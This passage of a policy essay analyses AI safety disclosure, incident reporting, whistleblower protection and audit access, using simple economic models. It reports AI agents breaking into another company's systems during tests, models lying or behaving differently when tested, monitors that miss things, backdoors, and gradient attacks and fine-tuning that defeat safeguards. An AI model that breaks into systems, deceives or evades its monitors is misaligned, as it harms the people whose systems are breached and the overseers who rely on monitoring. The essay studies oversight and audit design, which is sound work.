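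Economists call this process unravelling, and in real markets it tends to stop partway. Alan Mathios's *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000) compared salad dressings before and after American law made nutrition labels compulsory. Before the law, all the low-fat dressings had labels and most of the high-fat ones didn't, as the theory predicts. But the fattiest dressings lost market share once they had to carry labels, so shoppers had not been suspicious enough when labels were missing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Jin, Luca and Martin, found the same weakness in a laboratory game where players could reveal or hide a secret number from 1 to 5. Players hid the unfavourable numbers, and many of the people guessing them were too trusting unless they got repeated feedback.

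The theory also fits frontier AI poorly in two other ways. First, a developer at level 2 may be unable to prove that it is. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly confirm or refute. She adds that a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, but the essay gives her own views. Second, customers have limited reason to punish silence, because most of the people a catastrophe would hurt aren't customers.

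### When there may be nothing to disclose

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) showed that, even if results are easy to prove and customers are suspicious, unravelling also depends on everyone knowing that the company has a result. If it may not have one, it could be silent because it has nothing to disclose.

Suppose each developer has only a 60% chance of having a test result, whatever its true level of risk, and customers can't tell which developers have one. Of the developers with results, those at levels 1, 2 and 3 publish them, while those at levels 4 and 5 withhold them because customers may think they have nothing to publish.

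| Silent developers | Share of all developers | Average risk |
|---|---|---|
| No result | 40% | 3 |
| Result of 4 | 60% × 1/5 = 12% | 4 |
| Result of 5 | 60% × 1/5 = 12% | 5 |
| All silent developers | 64% | about 3.56 |

The last figure comes from weighting each group by its size:

(0.40 × 3 + 0.12 × 4 + 0.12 × 5) ÷ 0.64 = 2.28 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 3.56

Nobody gains by behaving differently. A developer at level 3 would look worse if it kept quiet, and one at level 4 would look worse if it published. Honest developers with no result are among those who lose, because customers rate them 3.56 when their true average is 3.

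A law that requires developers to publish every result leaves a company willing to break it in the same position as before, because an enforcer can't punish the company for hiding a result without proving that the result exists. The duty also changes how many results developers produce.

### Reasons not to look

Suppose each level of perceived risk in this example costs a developer $10 million in lost business. A developer that hasn't tested its model stays silent, and customers rate it 3.56. If it tests and can choose what to publish, it will reveal a 1, 2 or 3 and hide a 4 or 5. Its average rating will then be (1 + 2 + 3 + 3.56 + 3.56) ÷ 5, or about 2.62. Testing lowers its average rating by 0.94 of a level, which is worth $9.4 million, so it would pay $5 million for the test.

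Now suppose the law makes developers publish every result, and they all obey. A developer that publishes nothing must then have no result, so customers rate its untested model 3. A developer that tests will be rated anywhere from 1 to 5, which also averages 3. The test still costs $5 million and on average gains the developer nothing, so a developer that cares only about its reputation won't run it.

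Steven Shavell analysed this effect in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994). He and A. Mitchell Polinsky applied the analysis to dangerous products in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). They found that mandatory disclosure is better given what companies already know, but that companies learn more when they may withhold bad news, so either system can be better overall. The two systems work equally well if companies must pay for all the harm their products cause, because they then gain nothing by hiding a risk.

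Real developers have other reasons to test. They need to know what a model does to sell it, and they would rather find a fault before their customers do. They are most tempted to skip tests that can only cause them trouble, such as a search for signs that a model used inside the company is evading its monitors.

SB 53 is weakest on risks from developers' internal use of their models. Large developers must regularly summarize "any assessment" they make of these risks, in the wording quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but they don't have to make one. How much a company has to report each quarter therefore depends on how closely it examines its internal models, and a company that doesn't examine them will have nothing to report. The California Assembly committee's analysis accurately described the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how"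 they assess catastrophic risks.

The safety framework partly closes this gap, because a developer can be fined for skipping an assessment it promised there, but the developer decides what to promise. Nathan Calvin of Encode has criticised the framework Anthropic published to comply with SB 53 for containing no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the document as giving the company necessary flexibility, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Flexibility may be useful to a company whose methods change every few months, but here it also lets the company decide how much to tell the state. A simple amendment would require developers to assess internal use at fixed intervals and submit a summary each time.

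### What an incident report has to contain

Developers have less control over incident reports, because an event creates the duty to report whether or not the company wanted to know about it. But the reports can contain very little detail. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires only the date, whether the event involved internal use, the reasons it qualifies and "a short and plain statement" describing it. A company could meet these requirements in half a page, without attaching logs, explaining the cause or describing what it had done to prevent a repeat. If the Hugging Face break-in had been reportable, OpenAI could have written that agents in a security test had gained access to another company's data, without mentioning that 700 of them took part.

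California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it (McGuireWoods, 2025), while New York and Illinois will normally allow only 72 hours. A short deadline gives officials a better chance of limiting the damage, but a company may not understand an incident after three days. The EU's data-protection law also gives companies 72 hours to report a breach, but lets them send the details in stages. SB 53 allows developers to amend their reports when they learn more but doesn't require them to, so California may never receive the full explanation. Requiring follow-up reports would inform regulators more than shortening the first deadline further.

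California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must also accept reports from the public, a channel Hugging Face could have used in July. Reports of an imminent danger go to an appropriate authority, such as the police. The office or the Attorney General may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). That list doesn't include foreign governments or the victims of an incident. In New York the reports will go to DIGIT, the office that administers the RAISE Act, and in Europe to the AI Office.

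The public can't request California's incident reports, because the law exempts them from the state's Public Records Act, and the yearly summary will be anonymous. This may make companies more candid, but customers and investors won't be able to tell a developer with ten incidents from one with none. Confidential reporting therefore removes the pressure from customers and investors that Grossman and Milgrom relied on, and leaves the response entirely to officials.

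### Duties to look

How many incidents a company reports depends on how hard it searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) gives an unusually detailed example. It reports that a July search found three break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models but missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering files to share with METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January.

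Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The result is reassuring, though it is reasonable to want a different company's model to check some of Claude's work. The episode also shows that an outsider's request for records can bring out facts before the outsider has read anything. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the company discovers an incident, so a company that never searched would never be late. Had the January break-in been reportable there, the 15 days would have started in August.

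In the earlier example, if a duty to test raises the share of developers with results from 60% to 90%, and only those at level 5 keep quiet, customers rate a silent developer (0.10 × 3 + 0.18 × 5) ÷ 0.28, or about 4.29. Developers at level 4 now do better by publishing, as they do whenever the share is above five in six. Developers at level 5 stay silent as long as customers think a silent developer might have no results, so a duty to publish still matters for the worst results.

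However, a company that fears what testing would reveal can meet a duty to test by choosing easy tests. A duty to keep and search records is more likely to work, because an enforcer can check which records the company kept and what share of them it searched. LawAI's proposed duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures could begin with this requirement. A legislature could also count the reporting deadline from the day a company should have discovered an incident, so that the company could no longer postpone the deadline by not searching.

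### Employees who speak up

Employees often know that a result exists and how carefully the company obtained it, and no document reliably shows that care. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says the law greatly increases the number of safety problems that employees can report to the authorities. They can now report a developer for concealing a critical safety incident, and a large developer for misleading the public about its framework or violating it.

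LawAI calls SB 53's whistleblower provisions only a partial success. The law explicitly protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", so an engineer on a product team who notices something dangerous but legal is in a weaker position than a colleague on the safety team. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. Employees may take such concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or certain other colleagues.

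Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous complaints and update the employee who complained each month on the company's response. This could settle some problems early, but it could also alert managers to a complaint, and in a safety team of twelve people they may be able to guess who made it.

The best-known recent warning was a public essay by David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for its major launches and resigned in October 2026. As Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (2026) quotes it, Robinson wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that the remedy lay deeper than specific rules or new laws, in their culture. SB 53 has no general duty to be careful, so a complaint like this doesn't identify a violation. To qualify for the law's whistleblower protections, it would have to describe a specific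 and substantial danger, which is hard to do with a general lack of care. The protections also cover reports to officials and colleagues, not essays and interviews. They are most useful to someone with a narrower claim that is easier to prove, such as that the company drafted an incident report and never sent it.

### Protection for companies that report

A company that reports an incident may give the state evidence of its own wrongdoing. Suppose a report would reveal that a developer broke its safety framework, which carries a $1 million fine. If the developer doesn't report the incident, it has a 10% chance of being caught and fined $2 million, half of it for failing to report. Its expected fine is therefore $0.2 million (0.10 × $2 million) if it stays silent, compared with $1 million if it reports.

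The state could encourage reporting with a safe harbour, a rule that reduces or waives the penalty for anyone who reports promptly. SB 53 doesn't contain one. In this example, the developer would report if the fine for a reported breach were below $0.2 million. Waiving the fine entirely would also work, but the developer could then break its framework without being fined as long as it reported the breach. If the chance of discovery were above 50%, the developer would report even without a reduced fine, so better detection and whistleblower protection make a generous safe harbour less necessary.

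Aviation has the longest experience with this idea. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction about their descent and hit a ridge near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The US Federal Aviation Administration invited pilots to report their errors, but they didn't trust an agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 it arranged for NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports and remove the names. A pilot who reports within 10 days can generally avoid a penalty, but not for a deliberate violation, a crime or an accident. NASA has since received well over a million reports.

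A 2001 Danish law required air traffic controllers to report dangerous events and fined those who didn't. It gave immunity to those who reported within 72 hours, unless they had been grossly negligent. Naviair, which runs Denmark's air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. This is strong evidence that fear of punishment had suppressed reports. It is weaker evidence that the law made flying safer, because safety was already improving for many other reasons.

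Some of this would carry over to AI. California sends incident reports to an emergency office that, like NASA, doesn't impose fines, but the Attorney General can see the reports and does seek fines. A firmer barrier between the two offices would help. But a pilot who hides a dangerous fault may die of it, and radar, flight recorders and passengers often reveal an incident anyway, while a developer bears little of the harm and holds most of the evidence. Immunity alone would probably bring out fewer reports from AI companies than it did from controllers, so Denmark's combination looks like the better model. The immunity could cover mistakes and near misses while leaving the fine in place for a company that knowingly ignored its own safeguards.

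### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Public documents can leave out information that would change a reader's mind even when everything in them is true. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting on aims of their own was low. It argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities or severe misalignment that nobody had noticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm.

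Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case for METR after reading the company's internal version. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That makes the conclusion temporary, since each new model improves those abilities.

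They criticized the argument more than its conclusion. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that appeared only in the internal version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a careful reader of the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing what monitors miss helps anyone who wants to evade them, but the omission still made the company look better.

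Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that its comments led only to minor changes and didn't alter their conclusions. The company deserves credit for allowing criticism it could have stopped. But a veto raises Dye's problem again, because the public would probably never hear of a blocked review. If ten reviews appear and all are fairly favourable, readers can't tell whether another five were blocked.

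METR got better terms for its next review, though Anthropic could still redact non-public information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on them. METR again judged the catastrophic risk low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. When a redaction is disclosed, readers know that something has been withheld, but they still have to guess whether it is bad news or merely confidential.

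### Trade secrets, security and unread reports

A companion report, published the same day, shows how much secrecy can weaken disclosure. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its AI development was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and one sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

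Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he gave two reasons for them. He said that the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

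Confidential filing largely answers the commercial argument against disclosure, because it lets a company inform the regulator without informing its rivals. The argument is also stronger for some facts than for others. A company can usually reveal that its model helped novices with a pathogen without revealing how it trained the model. The speed of AI research is harder to disclose without giving away valuable secrets, because the information that would show the danger is nearly the same as the information the company wants to protect.

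Security can be a reason to limit what the state holds as well as what developers publish. Incident reports describing how models escaped their controls would interest foreign intelligence services, and a small state office may be easier to break into than the developer. SB 53 restricts access to the internal-use summaries to officials who need them. It also lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Developers judge their own redactions until an investigator has reason to ask about them, and the requirement to keep the full text may be the most valuable because it preserves the evidence that investigator would need.

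Another objection to disclosure duties is that few people will read the documents, but they don't need to, provided that somebody competent does and can make the results known. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider's *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) argued that compulsory disclosure to consumers routinely fails because people ignore the documents or can't use them. The chapter of Anthropic's report that METR reviewed in October runs to almost 60 pages before its appendix, and hardly any Claude users will open it. But The Midas Project read OpenAI's documents in February and made its findings known within days.

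Readers like these could do more if companies reported in the same form. Each developer chooses its own tests and how to describe them, so comparing two companies takes an expert days and may still be inconclusive. The legislature could require every public report to state which tests the developer ran, how many attempts it allowed the model, how long the testers worked and which planned tests it dropped. Disclosing the dropped tests matters most, because readers would otherwise not know that those results might have existed. Fewer people receive the confidential reports, and if there are too few officials to read them, nobody outside the company will know what they contain.

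## What can an auditor establish, and with what access?

An audit is an outsider's check on what a developer says about its models and precautions. Although it has a cost, it lets people outside the company verify facts that only the developer could otherwise see.

Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) works out when that cost is worth paying. Suppose a lender gives a shopkeeper $100 and can find out how the shop did only by spending $5 to examine its books. If the repayment depended on an unchecked report, the shopkeeper would report whatever figure let her repay the least. The repayment therefore has to be the same for every report the lender doesn't check, as in an ordinary loan. She repays $110, and the lender examines the books only if she says she can't pay, then takes whatever money there is. Townsend also noted that checking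 such claims at random could be cheaper than checking all of them.

A lender checks a shopkeeper's reports of bad news because they save the shopkeeper money, whereas a frontier developer usually saves money by reporting good news. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the good news was OpenAI's belief that the model lacked long-range autonomy, so an auditor with one week should have used it to check that belief.

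An auditor of an AI company can miss things, and a law that relies on audits has to allow for this. In Townsend's model, by contrast, an audit always reveals the truth.

### How often does an auditor have to look?

Suppose a developer saves S by leaving out a required safeguard and pays a fine of F if an auditor catches it. Let p be the probability of an audit and d the detection rate, meaning the share of violations that an audit catches. A developer that cares only about money will comply if its expected fine is at least as large as its saving:

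p × d × F ≥ S

If a developer saves $10 million by violating a requirement and the fine is $50 million, the fine deters the violation only if the probability of an audit (p) times the probability that the audit detects the violation (d) is at least 10 ÷ 50, or 0.2. The regulator therefore has to audit 20% of the time if audits detect every violation, and 40% of the time if they detect half. If audits detect only one violation in ten, even auditing every developer every time isn't enough, because the expected fine is 0.1 × $50 million = $5 million, which is less than the developer saves.

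Better access raises the detection rate but usually costs more. Suppose a deep audit costs $3 million and catches 90% of violations, while a shallow one costs $1 million and catches 30%. To deter violations, the regulator would need to use the deep audit about 22% of the time or the shallow one about 67% of the time, so either would cost about $0.67 million per developer on average. If the safeguard becomes more expensive, so that leaving it out saves $20 million, the regulator would need the deep audit about 44% of the time. The shallow audit could no longer deter the developer even if it were used every time, because the expected fine would be only 0.3 × 50 = $15 million. Deep access is therefore most valuable where the saving from leaving out a safeguard is large compared with the fine.

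Mistaken accusations also weaken deterrence, because a developer gains less from complying if it may be fined anyway. If the audit wrongly flags a share f of compliant developers, the condition becomes p × (d − f) × F ≥ S. When the audit that catches half of violations also wrongly flags one in ten compliant developers, the regulator has to use it 50% of the time instead of 40%.

The formula treats the detection rate as fixed, but a developer that knows where auditors can't look can cut corners there. If auditors test only released models, even excellent tests will miss problems in internal ones. An auditor who can follow up anything suspicious is harder to plan around than one with a fixed list of checks.

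Fines in Illinois are small enough to limit what audits can deter. The state will require an audit of large developers every year from 2028, so p is 1 and the condition becomes d × F ≥ S. With a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, a perfect audit deters only violations that save $1 million or less, and an audit that catches half of violations deters only those that save $500,000 or less. An EU fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion, enough to make the company worry about even a mediocre audit. Bad publicity adds to the deterrent in both places, but by an unknown amount.

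### From questions to employee-like access

Researchers classify audits by what the auditor can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes the first four levels in the table below, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the last.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this might establish | What the auditor can still miss |
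|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send the model questions and read its answers | The model gives dangerous help when someone asks in a certain way | Failures that the auditor's questions didn't trigger |
| Grey-box | See some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word | The model came close to giving a dangerous answer | Causes deeper inside the model |
| White-box | Inspect and alter the whole model | A little more training brings back an ability that the developer had suppressed | How the company uses the model |
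| Outside-the-box | Read code, training data, documents and internal test results | The company ran the tests it reported | Records that the company didn't make or hand over |
| Embedded | Work with the company's systems, staff and records much as an employee would | Staff respond to the alarms from a monitoring system | Activities outside the agreed scope |

A higher level of access doesn't always include the lower ones. An auditor could have a model's weights but never meet anyone who trained it, or interview the whole safety team without any access to the model.

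Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit. Auditors can try only a tiny share of a model's possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter and tend to miss rare failures, such as those caused by a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave). They also can't test a safety filter separately from the model behind it. And a developer that learns the test questions can correct its model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

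Auditors with white-box access can use gradients, which show how a small change to an input would change the output, to search for inputs that defeat a model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on open models, where they could see the gradients, and then tried them on the closed ones. Auditors with this access can also train the model a little further, which sometimes undoes its safety training after only a few harmful examples.

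Evidence from a model's internals can support a claim that something is absent, which is hard to do with the model's answers alone. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. With black-box access, she can only collect conversations in which it doesn't do this. With white-box access, she can check whether anything in the model's internal state indicates that a user has said he is conservative or liberal. If nothing does, she has a stronger reason to believe that the model won't adapt its answers this way. Casper and colleagues admit that such methods are imperfect, and no one can yet fully explain how a frontier model works.

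In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur argue for black-box access because it shows how the system would behave, works for any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. They call it the minimum an informative audit needs, and ask when auditors need more. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position that black-box access is not enough. It would be useful to know how much each further level of access adds, but neither paper measured this.

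### An experiment on access, data and computing power

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published on November 25, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much of these resources three audit tasks require. In their experiments, a small neural network called a probe does the auditor's work. It is trained on examples with known answers and then used to judge new ones.

They varied three resources: access, data (the number of queries) and computing power (represented by the size of the probe). A neural network calculates its answer in a series of layers. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the answer. At higher levels it also saw the scores or probabilities behind the answer, and then the results of the hidden layers, starting with those nearest the output. They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices.

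| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit question | How far apart are a model's average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's answer to this input, or its answer to another one? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
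| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| What helped most | Data and computing power | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

The classifiers in the fairness task make yes-or-no predictions, like a program that decides whether to approve a loan. The probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible gap. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from predictions alone, so an auditor who can collect enough of them has little need for the internals.

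In the manipulation case, by contrast, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a similar input that produced the opposite answer. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

When the probe saw only the answers, it scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the raw score behind each answer raised this by 0.08 on average. The last hidden layer added another 0.06, the middle one almost nothing and the first one 0.05, for an average of roughly 0.69, which is well above guessing but far from proof. With this extra access, more queries helped up to about 100 per model. In this test, letting the auditor ask more questions would not make up for a company's refusal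 to give access to a model's internals.

For the lie-detection task, Goyal and colleagues used existing transcripts from Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, four models whose weights anyone can download. In each transcript, a user asked the model whether a statement was true, and the model had hidden instructions either to be truthful or to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and got that statement right without them.

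| Average score for detecting lies | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, a probe given one of a model's hidden layers and 100 transcripts scored slightly higher than a probe given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Each additional layer raised the score by 0.01 or less, and making the probe 25 times larger raised it by at most 0.035. The value of access also depended on the model. With only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, and on Mistral more data could make up for missing layers.

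These scores fell sharply on kinds of lies that the probes hadn't been trained on. With full access and all the data, the average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind, models under pressure chose a different answer from the one they gave in neutral conditions. The probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 on these lies, about the same as guessing. More data often worsened performance on new kinds of lies, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to the old kind. These failures are a serious problem for auditors, who rarely know in advance what kind of deception they are looking for.

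### What the experiment can and can't settle

The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation tasks each took five numbers as input and, judging by the layer sizes that Goyal and colleagues give, had fewer than 1,000 parameters. The largest probe was therefore more than 200 times the size of the model it audited, while a real auditor's tools will usually be far smaller than a frontier model. The classifiers also had only three hidden layers, so "access to the first layer" means something quite different for them than for a large language model. The general explanations probably carry over to frontier models, since an average of outputs is visible in the outputs and a bare yes or no contains little evidence of where it came from. But regulators shouldn't use the numerical results to set access rules for those models.

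The lie-detection task used much larger models, but the lies came from a benchmark with known answers. In all three tasks the probe learned from labelled examples, and the fairness task used more than 1,000 classifiers. No auditor has that many frontier models with known faults. Goyal and colleagues point out that other methods might do better with the same resources, so their scores are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve under these conditions.

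The experiments also let the probes read hidden layers but did not cover further training, gradients, documents or interviews, which make up much of Casper and colleagues' case. The results support that case on manipulation and most of the lie detection, where answers alone were a poor substitute for hidden layers. They count against the assumption that more access is always worth having, because one layer gave almost all the benefit for detecting lies, and hidden layers made the probes slightly worse on one new kind of lie.

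Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that different aspects of access don't seem to be substitutes for each other. Some backdoors, for instance, are very hard to find by questioning a model, even if the auditor has all its training data. Goyal and colleagues found that some resources can replace others, depending on the task. A law that grants auditors a single level of access for every purpose will therefore give them too little for some questions and more than they need for others. A better law would state what an auditor has to establish and entitle her to the access, data and computing power needed to do so.

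According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess a model for systemic risk, unless they have shown that the model is as safe as an existing one or can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The Code's examples of adequate access include access to internal values, gradients, the model's written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found that the Code doesn't explain when each kind is necessary. Of the three levels they proposed, black-box access might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access for a large improvement, and white-box access for a leap in abilities or a release that depends on the result.

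Access also includes time. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but in 2025 outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. But during a longer evaluation, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version that differs from the one the evaluators saw.

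### From a model to a company

Even a thorough test establishes only how a model behaved in that test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make results informative beyond the settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Models may also behave differently when they detect signs that they are being tested, which makes any test weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

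An auditor can also assess one model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this can happen. A company may have a well-protected public model and a riskier internal one with wider permissions. It may change a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together, and good security on the public product is weak evidence of how well the company guards its model weights.

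Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. An audit at the lowest level takes weeks or a few months, relies mainly on questioning the model, and can catch honest mistakes but probably not fraud. The next level takes months and adds internal documents and interviews. At the third, auditors stay for years, have white-box access and can examine anything that concerns them. The highest would detect a company actively trying to deceive its auditors. In January 2026 they thought only the lowest level was immediately achievable, though they expected the second to become possible within months.

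Under this scheme, a reassuring report from a three-week audit is very weak evidence if the company is dishonest. The audit can still be useful, because many failures are honest mistakes. But readers need to know the audit's level before they rely on its result, and a poor audit can do harm by making regulators less suspicious than they should be.

Examining a company's models can't answer some questions about the company, including whether it follows its own safety framework, which Illinois will require auditors to check. To find out whether staff review the alarms from a monitoring system, an auditor needs access to the alarm logs and the people who receive the alarms, and perhaps a chance to trigger one herself. METR tried something like this in March 2026, in what Charnock, Williams and colleagues call the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. One METR employee spent three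 weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several weaknesses that a questionnaire couldn't have revealed, because Anthropic didn't know about them.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research had much less room to choose their questions when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Goyal and colleagues call it the only external investigation of the incident. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, in a visit period that ran into August 2026, and could examine only seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't question the main model involved, and OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from their report.

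The researchers also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues. They had so much material that they had to give a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Three people working eight-hour days for six days would have 144 hours in total, or about seven minutes for each of the roughly 1,200 agents in the incident.

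Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the investigation was meant to take two days but grew to six, over three visits. The researchers noticed gaps in the data and told OpenAI, but received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had stopped after two days, they might have based their findings on the incomplete set.

An auditor who depends on the company for records can check what they contain, but she can't easily check that she has all of them. The gaps in the records at OpenAI were noticeable, but a missing file that left no trace would have gone unnoticed, and there is no public evidence about whether any such files existed. Direct access to the systems that store the logs would help, because the auditor could then make her own copy.

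METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments, but said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that some of their drafting and redaction decisions took into account the risk that developers might stop inviting outsiders after serious incidents. An auditor with a legal right of entry wouldn't have to consider that risk.

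The investigation could therefore establish a good deal about what the agents did, as far as the transcripts showed it. It was much less suited to establishing whether OpenAI had taken enough care before the incident, which a regulator would want to know when deciding on a penalty.

### Why developers limit access

Developers' most obvious concern is that auditors will learn trade secrets and take them to a rival. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues cite research showing that even outsiders with limited access can work out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to words. An auditor with access to the safety filters would also learn how to get around them, and criminals could use that knowledge if it leaked.

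A developer can reduce this risk by letting auditors run their analyses on its own servers, where they can study the model's internals but cannot copy its weights. Casper and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which auditors write and debug their tests on a mock model and the developer then runs them on the real one. This protects secrets well, but the auditor must trust that the developer ran the right test on the right model, and the manipulation experiment shows how hard it can be to detect a substitution from answers alone.

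Bringing auditors on site avoids some of these problems. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear facilities. AI companies can likewise have auditors work in secure rooms with temporary accounts, check their backgrounds, and require them to sign confidentiality agreements and wait before working for a competitor. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

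Some protections also make audits worse. Reuters reports that companies and evaluators have discussed having employees watch embedded teams. That might prevent leaks, but an engineer is less likely to admit that her team skipped a test if a colleague from the legal department is in the room. Similarly, auditors who can see only the information necessary for an agreed task can't pursue something unexpected. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest a better default, in which evaluators receive whatever they ask for unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing.

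Audits also take up staff time and can delay a release. Standard contracts and a single employee to handle the auditors' requests would reduce both problems but not eliminate them. An audit may also uncover something embarrassing or illegal, and companies have less incentive to solve that problem. Usually, the company and the auditor agree beforehand on what the auditor will publish and what the company can redact. But if the company can redact findings because they are bad, outsiders can no longer use the audit to verify them.

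OpenAI balanced these interests in the agreements it signed with four assessors on November 16. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes their terms. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers. It will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it if they did. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

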